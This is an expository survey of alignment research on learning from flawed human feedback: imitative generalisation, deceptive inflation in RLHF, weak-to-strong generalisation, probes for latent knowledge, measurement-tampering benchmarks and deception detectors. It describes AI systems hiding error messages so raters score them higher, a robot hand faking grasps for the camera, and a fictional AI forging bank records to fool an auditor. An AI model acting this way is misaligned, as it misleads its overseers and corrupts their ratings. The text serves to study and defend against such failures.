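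The two-head method tries to adjust a network's inductive bias. Imitative generalisation, also called learning the prior, uses human judgement in place of that bias. People judge which explanation of the data is plausible, and the network only has to predict the judgements people make when given that explanation.

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, which is based on work with Christiano at OpenAI, illustrates the method with photos of dogs. The labellers know what dogs are but can't identify the breeds. They have a labelled set of photos, D, in which every husky stands on snow, and an unlabelled set, D′, in which some huskies stand on grass. A network trained on D might learn that white pixels in the bottom half of a photo mean "husky", since this rule fits D as well as the rule that huskies are fluffy dogs that look like wolves. A person would find the second rule far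 more plausible.

The method searches for written instructions, z, that tell people how to label the photos. It chooses the instructions with the highest value of

log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over the labelled photos in D. Prior(z) is the probability a person gives to the instructions before seeing the data, and P(y | x, z) is the probability a person gives to label y for photo x if the instructions are correct. This is the usual formula for updating beliefs on evidence, with human judgements supplying both parts.

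The search evaluates far more instructions than people could read, so developers train two networks to imitate these judgements. They collect new judgements as the search continues, so that the networks keep working on material like their training data. At the end, people use the best instructions to label a sample of photos from D′, and a final network learns from those labels. People, rather than a network, extend the rule from snow to grass when they read "a husky is a large, fluffy dog" and look at a husky on a lawn.

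Suppose people consider the rule about fluffy dogs 10,000 times as plausible as the rule about white pixels. If both rules fit the photos equally well, the rule about dogs scores higher by ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2. But if the rule about pixels fits slightly better, giving each correct label a probability of 0.96 instead of 0.95, it gains ln(0.96/0.95) ≈ 0.0105 per photo and overtakes the other rule after about 880 photos. Human judgement therefore decides between rules that fit equally well, but enough data will outweigh it if one rule fits consistently better. If labellers had accepted bribes, instructions that mention the bribes would eventually overtake those that don't, though people could at least read the written instructions.

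A reader pointed out that a system working on familiar material can still fail in rare cases. Suppose a system gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1 in 10,000, trains on 1,000 answers, and then gives 10,000 more. The chance of seeing a catastrophic answer in training is about 10%, but the chance of at least one in use is about 63%. Christiano agreed that the method controls only average quality and needs another technique for rare failures. He also expected the resulting classifier to remain vulnerable to images designed to fool it.

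The hardest part is finding a form for z that contains what a network can learn and that people can still understand. Written instructions are difficult to search for because there is no smooth way to improve a text step by step. They may also be impractically long, as a description of everything a vision model has learned about images would be. It is even less clear how to write useful instructions about protein folding.

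An alternative is to let z be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect, such as "neuron 327 indicates dog ears". Even a blind person could label a photo by checking which detectors respond. But notes that wrongly called a snow detector a husky detector would fit D perfectly, and to catch the mistake, people would have to notice that ears, tail and coat had no effect on the detector. Christiano later said that z would probably have to be about as large as the network's own weights, and that the method might in some sense only restate the original problem. People would still need a way to understand what a network has learned.

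### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

Neither proposal specifies how labellers go wrong. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume a particular kind of error and derive its effect on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their evaluator is sincere and rates consistently but sees only part of what the system did. For example, users of a chatbot that browses the web rate its answer without seeing the pages it read.

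A trajectory, s, is the sequence of states that the system passes through, and its return, G(s), is the total value of those states to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only observations, o = O(s), and has a belief B(s | o) about which trajectory produced them. The apparent return is the average under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′),

with the sum running over every trajectory s′ that the evaluator considers possible. The evaluator's choices between two sets of observations follow the usual reward-model formula, with β times the apparent return in place of the score, where β measures how consistent the choices are.

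Ordinary training treats these choices as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it learns G_obs instead of G. It then selects the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest average apparent return, J_obs, whereas the evaluator wants the one with the highest average true return, J.

The overestimation error of a trajectory is max(0, G_obs − G) and its underestimation error is max(0, G − G_obs). Lang and his co-authors use averages of these errors to define two failures, both relative to a reference policy:

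- Deceptive inflation means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs.
- Overjustification means that the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower J.

The first policy looks better partly because the evaluator is more mistaken about it. The second gives up real value to correct the evaluator's unfairly low impression, like a PhD student who spends a whole supervision meeting proving how much work they did last week. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

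The main theorem applies when each state always produces the same observation. Suppose training selects a policy that is optimal for J_obs but not for J. Compared with any policy that is optimal for J but not for J_obs, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because, for any policy, J_obs − J equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so this difference is larger, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

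### Hiding the error message

In one of their examples, a system installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 and a failed one subtracts 5. The system can also run the installation with error messages switched off, but a failure hidden this way loses 1 further point because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

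Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. If the log shows only the drivers, the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the system stopped there, for a return of 1, and a 50% chance that it hid a failure, for a return of −5, so the apparent return is −2. A visible failure has a return of −4, so a hidden failure looks better than a visible one even though its actual return is −5.

| After installing the drivers | True average return | Apparent average return |
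|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. The evaluator overestimates this policy by an average of 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 points. If the evaluator were more than 5/6 sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure, training would select the honest installation.

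But more suspicion isn't always safer. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The best policy is to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. To the evaluator, however, stopping appears to be worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4, while attempting the installation openly is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5. In this example of overjustification, training selects the attempt, which almost always fails, because its log proves that the system hid nothing.

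A designer who knew the evaluator's beliefs could account for them when training the system. If a silent log leads the evaluator to expect −2 on average, the designer can treat the rating as a judgement of all the possibilities the evaluator considers, rather than of the hidden failure. Lang and colleagues prove that this recovers the true return function up to a constant and a set of functions they call the ambiguity, which contains every change to the returns that would leave all the evaluator's ratings the same.

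In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not error messages were on. Suppose an evaluator seeing this log thinks there is an 80% chance that error messages were on. The ratings then show only that 0.8 × (value with errors on) + 0.2 × (value with errors off) = 10. Values of 10 and 10 fit, but so do 0 and 50, and a system trained on the second pair would switch errors off. More feedback of the same kind cannot rule out the second pair.

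The researchers tested the correction on a simulated evaluator in four versions of their installation examples. Training that used the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three of them, while ordinary training found it in none. Ambiguity remained in the one failure and also in one of the successes, which the researchers attributed to luck. The simulation supplied the evaluator's exact beliefs, which nobody has for a real person. The researchers prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, but the proof assumes there is no ambiguity.

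### Working out what the evaluator believed

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) assume that people think in features, such as "the code is valid" or "the robot is holding the ball", since real evaluators don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of computer states. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watching video of a simulated robot hand sometimes praised it for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner with an accurate model of the evaluators' beliefs could attribute the praise to grasping rather than to the hand's actual position.

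A human belief model has four parts: a list of features, the true strength of each feature in every trajectory, the strength the evaluator believes it has in each observation, and any known restrictions on the evaluator's values. The true return is the sum of each feature's true strength times its value to the evaluator. The rating is the same sum with believed strengths in place of true ones. If the learner knows those beliefs, it can work out the values from the ratings and then combine them with the true strengths to calculate the true return.

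The paper illustrates this with an evaluator who judges computer code by whether it has a security vulnerability, has a syntax error, is simple and is valid. One piece of code is valid but has a vulnerability that the evaluator misses, so its true strengths are (1, 0, 0, 1) and its believed strengths are (0, 0, 0, 1). If the evaluator notices no vulnerability in any of the other examples either, the ratings contain no information about how much vulnerabilities matter. A learner could then conclude that the evaluator likes vulnerabilities without contradicting any of the feedback.

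Adding one piece of code with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice removes the ambiguity. Suppose the evaluator values validity at 2 and vulnerabilities at −5. The code with the missed vulnerability is rated 2, and the code with the noticed one is rated 2 − 5 = −3. A learner given what the evaluator noticed infers a value of 2 for validity from the first rating and −5 for vulnerabilities from the second. It can then correct the first rating to −3. A learner that treats every vulnerability as noticed has two different ratings for code with identical features.

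In general, the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every trajectory are a weighted combination of the features that people believe they see in the examples. With four features that can vary independently, this takes at least four suitably different examples. Prior knowledge can replace an example. For instance, if we already know that a child dislikes moral lessons in stories exactly as much as they like scary stories, learning the strength of one preference also gives the other.

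Nobody has a complete list of the features that people use, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement. A broader belief model can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one can. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, which may already contain human concepts. The broader model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, but when it leaves no ambiguity, the learner can use it to recover the right values.

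### What the methods assume about labellers

The belief models require sincere evaluators because they assume that ratings follow from what people believe and value. A restaurant customer who gives five stars in return for a free dessert would appear to have enjoyed the meal. A designer could add the dessert to the model, but only after finding out about it. The model can also include an optical illusion if its effect on belief is known, but not an input that makes someone press a key without forming a belief.

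Christiano's two-head method doesn't require knowledge of what labellers believe, so in principle it can handle both bribes and deception. It requires a set of questions that ordinary labellers answer correctly, and a better process that catches some of their errors on other questions. Christiano also advises keeping adversaries away from the data, which helps with all three kinds of manipulation. Only the data collected before training needs this protection.

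Imitative generalisation moves the trust from the labels to the explanations. People don't need to recognise a husky, but they must be able to tell a sensible explanation from one that only sounds convincing. This is hard because the search selects explanations partly for how plausible people find them, so the top result could exploit the judges' weaknesses, as in the search for the video most likely to get the label "apple".

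Several papers from 2026 study related problems, though none tests these proposals directly. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) reverses the situation in Lang's model, so that the learner is the one missing information, such as the user's beliefs, goals and mood. The learner estimates these from the history of the interaction. Modelling the labeller in this way introduces its own errors, because mistakes in the learner's model of how the user's beliefs, goals and mood change lead to mistakes in the inferred reward.

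Other work tries to improve the labels through debate, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers before a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a weaker judge labels a stronger model's answers better after a debate than after seeing the answer alone or hearing a single adviser argue for it. As the title indicates, debate helps. The paper also cites 2025 results from four oversight games, in which debate did best of the methods tested, but every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

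*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) starts about half of its judges with a correct belief and the rest with a false one. This design can show both whether debate corrects mistaken judges and whether it misleads those who were right. The contrast in the title matters for both cost and accuracy because developers often replace human raters with cheaper AI models.

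Better judgements do not settle which rule a network learns from them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theories of oversight have neglected this question. They typically focus on how a person can check an answer, for example by having an AI system supply values that make a logical formula true. According to the paper, AI systems' advantage over people will probably come less from raw computation than from facts they have learned about the world, as with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. A person can check the values in a formula one by one, but there is no comparable proof for a pattern learned from thousands of proteins.

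## Experiments on training with labels known to be wrong

Researchers who know the right answers can withhold some of them from training to find out which rule a learner has adopted. In 2021, Christiano proposed an experiment of this kind to test whether a model that learns to be honest about some questions is honest about others. He imagined a language model like GPT-3 that has learned to predict English and French text. To predict French well, it has to pick up grammar, word meanings and the tone of a passage. Trainers then fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset) to answer questions in English about French sentences. They correct its answers about grammar and definitions, which they can look up, but act as if they can't judge tone. Afterwards, bilingual speakers check its answers about tone.

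Christiano guessed that this version would fail, so he suggested also rewarding plausible answers about tone. Suppose the question is whether a writer is angry or sad. A person who speaks no French can see that "'en colère' means 'angry'" doesn't answer it. They can also see that "this word suggests sadness" is the right kind of answer, but not whether it is correct. Rewarding plausibility therefore leaves only models that tell the truth and models that make up convincing answers. Because the model already has to be accurate about grammar and definitions, being accurate about everything might be the easiest rule to learn.

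A commenter put the chance of a negative result above 80%, arguing that complete honesty would fit the training, but so would giving coherent answers that are often wrong, whatever the error rate. Christiano replied that coherence is difficult, because a model must understand what people mean by a term to use it consistently. He put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50%.

Another commenter said the outcome could be hard to interpret. Suppose a model trained on correct answers about tone gives coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time, and one trained only for coherence does so 17% of the time. The gap might mean that the second model has learned things about tone that it doesn't use in its answers, or that the correct answers taught the first model something new about tone. Christiano said he would tentatively count this as a negative result.

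He also worried that French was too easy a test, since the internet already has honest explanations of French sentences. A model that plays Go and answers questions about its games would be a better test. He did not expect GPT-3 to learn the instrumental policy of telling people what they want to hear, so a failure would more likely have an ordinary cause.

### Why random errors cancel out

Christiano's design withholds labels, but most experiments so far have supplied wrong ones, the simplest of which are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labelled images to standard collections of correctly labelled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a small image-recognition network still classified 91% of new digits correctly after training with 100 random labels for every correct one. On CIFAR-10, which has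 ten kinds of object, a larger network reached 85% with ten random labels for every correct one.

If an image of a seven has 101 labels, one correct and 100 random, the random labels include about ten of each digit. "Seven" therefore appears about 11 times and every other digit about ten times. Training nudges the network's weights towards each label. The nudges from the random labels roughly cancel, while the small surplus of "seven" labels adds up over thousands of such images.

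Networks average these nudges over a batch of examples before changing their weights, so larger batches should cancel the noise better, and Rolnick and colleagues found that they did. When they simulated an infinitely large batch, accuracy did not fall as the noise increased. But more noise did require more correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

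Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a related result for errors that are equally likely to produce any wrong label. Given enough data, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy if the probability of an error is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. For ten digits, the limit is 90%, just above the 89% of labels (about 90 of every 101) that were wrong in the MNIST experiment.

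Rolnick and colleagues also tested uneven errors by making one wrong digit more common than the others, as happens when people often mistake a seven for a one. With 20 noisy labels for each correct label, accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong digit was almost as common as the right digit.

In all these tests, the chance of an error depended at most on the digit, never on the particular image. If 5% of sevens have no crossbar and labellers mark all of those as "one", only 5% of the labels for sevens are wrong. But a seven without a crossbar never gets the right label, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't create a surplus of correct labels for these images. The researchers assumed that errors come from a random process, not an adversary, and a manipulated labeller breaks that assumption.

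### Weak supervisors and strong students

Less capable labellers make errors that are neither random nor deliberate. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models to stand in for people who supervise a system more capable than themselves. The team, at OpenAI, fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. To find out how well the student could have done, they fine-tuned another copy of it on correct labels and called its score the ceiling. They measured success by

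gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied widely.

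| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers (up to nearly 80%) |
| Chess puzzles | From near 0% to above 40% | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer a rater prefers | About 10% | Extra training on the answers without the ratings (10 to 20 points more) |

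The last task is the one developers use to train reward models, and it had the worst results. Its "correct" labels are human preferences, so even the ceiling only measures how well a model predicts what raters prefer.

Burns and colleagues found several signs that students copied their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student often improved and then got worse during its first pass through the training data. If the researchers had stopped training when the student performed best, students would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on the rating task and 15 more on the language tasks. But finding that point requires correct labels, which a real supervisor wouldn't have.

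Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have repeated some of the supervisors' mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student has repeated the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of questions, which is at least a third of those mistakes.

Larger students, however, copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although one might expect more capable learners to model their labellers better. Burns and colleagues suggest that another model's errors may be hard for a language model to reproduce from limited data. The confidence reward, a term in the training loss that favours the student's own confident predictions even when they contradict the labels, reduced copying further. In a few tasks, the student then matched the truth better than it matched its training labels.

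The rise and fall in accuracy gives some support to both sides of the LessWrong argument about stopping training early. Stopping early can prevent students from learning many of the errors, but these students began to learn them during a single pass through the data.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) provides some theory for these results. For classification, it derives upper and lower limits on the student's errors, and finds that the student is constrained mainly by the quality of its supervisor and the training objective. A good supervisor has to be both accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. The paper also advises against training the student for too long, because it will overfit the weak labels. For another class of tasks, it proves under certain assumptions that the student can beat its supervisor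 by at least the amount by which the two disagree, so the guaranteed gain is zero if the student copies the supervisor perfectly.

### Errors that are easy to copy

If a student outperforms its supervisor because the supervisor's mistakes are hard to copy, making them easier to copy should remove the advantage. Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers that answered science questions using features from inside a language model. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so it could reproduce every decision the supervisor made. The student did hardly any better than the supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student did much better than the labels it was trained on.

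A similar comparison used full language models. Every set of labels had the same error rate, but the errors fell on different questions: those the weak model got wrong, a random selection, the longest, the shortest, those a strong model was least confident about, or those it got right with the most confidence. The students' results varied widely. Students learned to copy errors on the longest questions much faster than they learned a weak model's errors. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

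In the most extreme version, the researchers put the supervisor's answer into the question. Each prompt ended with a remark such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", and the remark always matched the label. Ordinary training recovered an average of 0.2% of the gap, down from about 20% without the remark. The confidence reward recovered about 5%, down from about 80%, though this varied a lot between tasks. With such an easy clue to the labels, the students learned almost entirely to predict them.

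Current language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which gives them practice at predicting what people say, but they have no comparable practice at predicting the mistakes of a small language model. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that copying the supervisor's mistakes may be a bigger problem with human supervisors than their main results suggest. Larger students tended to copy less, but GPT-4 is several generations old, and that trend may not continue in models that are much better at predicting people.

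"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also cautions that a student that has read correct answers on the internet needs only a hint to produce them, whereas nobody has written down the answers to questions beyond human ability. To reduce this advantage, the researchers used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photos for a newer vision model that had learned from images without any labels. The newer model still recovered about half the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the accuracy it would have reached with correct labels.

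### Alice, Bob and the truth inside a model

A student that gives the supervisor's wrong answer might still represent the right one internally, as the predictor in the diamond thought experiment does. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models to test this. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular systematic error when "Bob" appeared. In one task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects "24 + 31 = 55", which Alice marks true, and accepts "24 + 31 = 65". In another, he judges whether one sentence contradicts another by checking for words such as "not" and "never". The team made 96 models, one for each combination of 12 tasks and eight base models of up to 12 billion parameters.

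They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. A probe trained on Alice's examples could learn to detect either what is true or what the model is about to say. These match in Alice's examples but differ in Bob's, so testing the probe on Bob's examples shows which one it learned.

The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true example above a random false one, so guessing would score 50%. They compared the scores with a floor, set by a probe trained on Bob's labels, and a ceiling, set by a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling when trained on Alice's examples and tested on Bob's.

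In a harder test, which resembles Christiano's proposal, the researchers trained the probe only on the easiest quarter of Alice's examples and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type of probe recovered 75% of the gap between the average floor of 0.53 and the average ceiling of 0.87, which corresponds to a score of about 0.79. Recovery ranged from 40% on science questions to 92% on judging sentiment, excluding two tasks where the floor and ceiling were too close for a meaningful comparison.

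Probes in the middle layers tended to follow the truth, but probes nearer the output behaved less predictably. The truth could still be decoded there, as a probe trained on correct labels in Bob's contexts scored 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's.

These results are evidence against the idea that training on wrong answers erases a model's information about the right ones. But half the fine-tuning rewarded correct answers, so keeping that information improved the model's performance in training. Some of Bob's errors also depend on the truth, since a model has to work out the correct sum before it can add one to the first digit. This dependence can't fully explain the results, because a model can check for "not" and "never" without understanding the sentences, and the best probes still recovered 86% of the gap on that task.

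Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model's output shouldn't be trusted. They recorded the probes' readings from every layer on Alice's easy examples, then measured how far the readings on a new example departed from the usual pattern. They built this detector without any of Bob's examples. Given one of Bob's hard examples and one of Alice's, it rated Bob's as more unusual 95% of the time.

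### Searching for truth without labels

One response to untrustworthy labels is to avoid using them, as contrast-consistent search does. The 2022 study that found directions carrying information about truth in models' activations used this method. It turns each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no", and looks for a direction that gives them probabilities adding up to one. It also favours confident probabilities, because otherwise it could give every statement 0.5.

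In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that features unrelated to knowledge also pass this test. For example, a probe could respond only to whether a question mentions a planet. If it does, the probe gives the "yes" statement a probability of 1 and the "no" statement 0. If it doesn't, the probe reverses them. This probe passes because its two probabilities always add up to one and are as extreme as possible, but they have nothing to do with whether the statements are true. In the paper's experiments, methods of this kind picked out whichever feature was most prominent.

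They expect a harder version of the problem to persist in future methods, where a probe may find what a simulated character believes instead of what the model itself represents as true. Language models learn to continue text by many kinds of writer, so they may represent several writers' opinions. Consistency checks have the same weakness here as in the vault, because someone who firmly but wrongly believes that the diamond is safe also gives consistent answers.

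The Alice and Bob models provide some evidence for this worry. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when the researchers ran it on Alice's easy examples, but only 15% when they ran it on all the examples together, as someone without trusted labels would have to. A related method, which looks for the direction in which the paired statements differ most, fell from 54% to 36% with the same change.

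In 2025, Wen and others applied the idea of consistency to fine-tuning. Their unsupervised elicitation method trains a language model on labels it generates itself. A search selects labels that predict one another well without contradiction. The worry about simulated characters also applies here, because the opinions of one mistaken but consistent person would also predict one another.

### Measurements that someone has faked

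Bob's errors follow an arbitrary rule, whereas the errors in the vault come from someone tampering with the evidence, a cause that the model can represent. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns this situation into four sets of text problems. In one set, each problem is a short Python program that starts with a diamond in a vault. A "protector" and a "robber" then run a few commands, and the program measures how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when it prints them.

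A robber might remove the diamond while a rock of the same hardness remains in the vault. If other commands have made the vault always show the right shine and print the word "Diamond", all three measurements indicate that the diamond is there. As in the thought experiment, a model that predicts the measurements correctly has to account for the tampering.

The training data has 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, for which the learner never receives the true answers. All three measurements are positive in 50% of the untrusted programs, made up of 40% where the diamond is really there and 10% where it is missing. A rule that treats the measurements as correct fits every trusted example and is right for 80% of the untrusted programs where all three are positive, but it can't distinguish a real diamond from a faked one.

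Another set consists of stories in which an AI system has to reach a profit target. In some, the system forges a bank website and transaction records to fool an auditor. GPT-4 supplied the measurements by predicting what the auditor would find, and the "truth" by predicting whether the money was really there. Comparing the measurements with the "truth" therefore means comparing two of GPT-4's predictions about fictional events.

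Roger and colleagues found techniques that beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets, but didn't reach the best achievable performance. For comparison, they also trained models on the true answers, and these models identified real diamonds easily. The difficulty was in choosing the right rule when the trusted examples also fitted a wrong one.

### An offer of $100

The experiments described so far used wrong labels or unreliable measurements, but Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, found that reward models can learn an unintended rule even when the training labels are right. They trained reward models to choose which of two responses follows an instruction better, then tested them on a different kind of instruction. They built 69 such pairs of training and test data and collected 15 of the most challenging into a benchmark.

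A version of the language model LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters was trained to judge answers to Python programming tasks, then judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. After training on easy visual puzzles, it scored 75% on much harder ones. The researchers found that these scores were high partly because reward models usually preferred whichever response looked more like ordinary text.

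To test what reward models had learned, Clymer and colleagues wrote examples in which following the instruction conflicts with what a typical person might do. One simplified example is a request to name an animal that barks, with an instruction not to answer in capitals even though doing so would earn $100. The right response is "dog" in lower case. Reward models often failed on questions like this, in which the promised reward for a wrong answer was $100 or a free personal trainer. Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise a persona familiar from internet text rather than to judge whether a response follows the instruction.

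This resembles Christiano's bribe, except that the money goes to the writer of the response, not the labeller. It suggests that a system can apply knowledge of human motives to its judgements even if it has never seen a bribed label. That weakens the argument that accurate labels give a learner no reason to model people, at least for learners that start as predictors of human text.

The researchers also tried methods that adjust a model's internal representations directly. Several did better than standard fine-tuning, but they still scored close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 changes. The models were small by present standards, so their scores are weak evidence of how often a current reward model would make the same mistake.

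### Testing lie detectors

More recent work has investigated when a capable model says something false although it has the correct information. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model is given several worked examples in which a special marker always appears beside the correct answer, then a question with the marker beside a wrong answer. If the model chooses the marked answer and justifies it with an argument about the subject that never mentions the marker, the researchers count the explanation as a lie. The marker works much like the supervisor's remark in the weak-to-strong experiments, since both indicate which answer to expect.

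Anthropic also tested ways to make models more honest. Its best fine-tuning method, which trains a model to respond honestly when users encourage deception, raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Adding suitable instructions to the prompt raised it to 65%. For detecting lies, asking a model whether its own statement was truthful gave an average score of 0.82 on the ranking measure used for the probes, and the researchers found it difficult to clearly improve on this. They note that their test models had learned to lie but not to defend their lies consistently, for example when the same model is used as a lie detector. A model that did so would presumably be harder to catch by asking.

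Researchers can evaluate deception detectors only if they have examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks such examples. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal.

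One difficulty is telling whether a model gives wrong answers as a strategy or out of habit. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may want its owner to think it needs the toilet, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. They think it is probably carrying out a trained response, without trying to make Alice believe anything. The same may be true of a model that makes errors whenever it sees Bob's name, so a detector that works on such a model might fail on one that lies strategically.

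Researchers often try to get a model to deceive by placing it in a fictional scenario, which can make it unclear whether the model is deceiving or following an instruction to play a character. A prompt can also change what a model represents as true, so a model that contradicts an answer it gave in a different context may be answering sincerely both times.

Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds, including checking only whether the model knowingly says something false and using its written reasoning to decide which statements are lies. They think these would help but would not be enough on their own. Checking for known falsehoods is better suited to distinguishing a direct translator from a human simulator, because neither definition involves an intention to deceive. But it still requires a way to establish what the model represents as true, which is harder when a prompt changes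 the model's beliefs.

### From simulated errors to manipulated people

Bob's name, like the offer of $100 in Christiano's video, lets the learner predict when a label will be false. The results on Alice and Bob therefore suggest that a network trained on labels from openly bribed people might still represent the object correctly, even while it outputs the bribed answer. If a bribe leaves no trace in the input, the errors look random to the learner and can cancel out, as long as the right label remains the most common one for similar inputs.

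The fake diamonds simulate deception, with measurements in place of a person who sees only part of the evidence. The labels that were wrong on the longest questions may be the closest match to hacking. A feature unrelated to the right answer, the question's length, determined the label, just as a pattern of flashing lights could make people press a key. Students learned this error quickly.

People's mistakes may be harder or easier for a model to copy than the errors in these experiments. A labeller might refuse one bribe and accept another, or notice a trick the second time. Burns and colleagues suggest checking their results by having young schoolchildren supervise a strong model, which would replace a small model's errors with human ones.

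An experiment could test the effect of bribes more directly by paying people to mislabel some images, with a different inducement for each group. Suppose the training set includes images with cash offers, which people have mislabelled, but no images with threats. If the learner later mislabels images with threats too, it has learned something general about what motivates people. If it mislabels only the images with cash offers, it has learned a narrower rule, such as "offers of money get the label". If it labels both kinds correctly, it has kept to a rule about the objects despite the errors.

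## Experiments in which the trained system can influence its evaluators

In most experiments with wrong labels, the researchers chose the errors before training began. But a robot or chatbot trained on ratings of its own behaviour can cause new errors in those ratings during training.

A system can learn to fool its raters even if nothing in it represents them. Suppose a robot hand is learning to grasp a ball and at first moves almost at random. In 90% of attempts it obviously misses, in 2% it grasps the ball, and in 8% it stops between the ball and the camera, which looks like a grasp on video. Raters approve both the real and the apparent grasps. If each round of training doubles the weight of approved movements, then after five rounds the hand grasps the ball in about 16% of attempts and only appears to in about 62%. The fake grasp ends up more common than the real one because the hand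 made it more often at the start, and the program controlling the hand needs no information about cameras or people for this to happen.

### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reported the real case behind this example, the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

The post accompanied a method from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The method resembles training chatbots on human feedback, except that people choose between video clips one or two seconds long. They keep judging clips of a robot's latest behaviour as it trains. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, and about 70 simulated hours of practice.

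The reward model assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, so it never predicts a choice with more than 95% confidence. This accounts for random mistakes, but not for a camera angle that misleads most viewers in the same way.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues found that collecting feedback throughout training stopped the robot from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. If the reward model scores some movement too highly, people soon see clips of it and mark it down. This doesn't prevent the fake grasp, because the new clips also mislead people.

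OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the video, which made depth easier to judge. This gave people better evidence without requiring a model of their mistakes, but someone first had to notice that the hand wasn't holding anything.

### Optimising against a reward model

A system can also exploit errors in the reward model that people wouldn't make. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Their reward model learned from about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries.

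People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this method to those written by the posts' own authors in 61% of comparisons. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The researchers also checked the labellers' judgements against their own. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

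The training included a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. The full reward for a summary was

r − β log(new probability / original probability),

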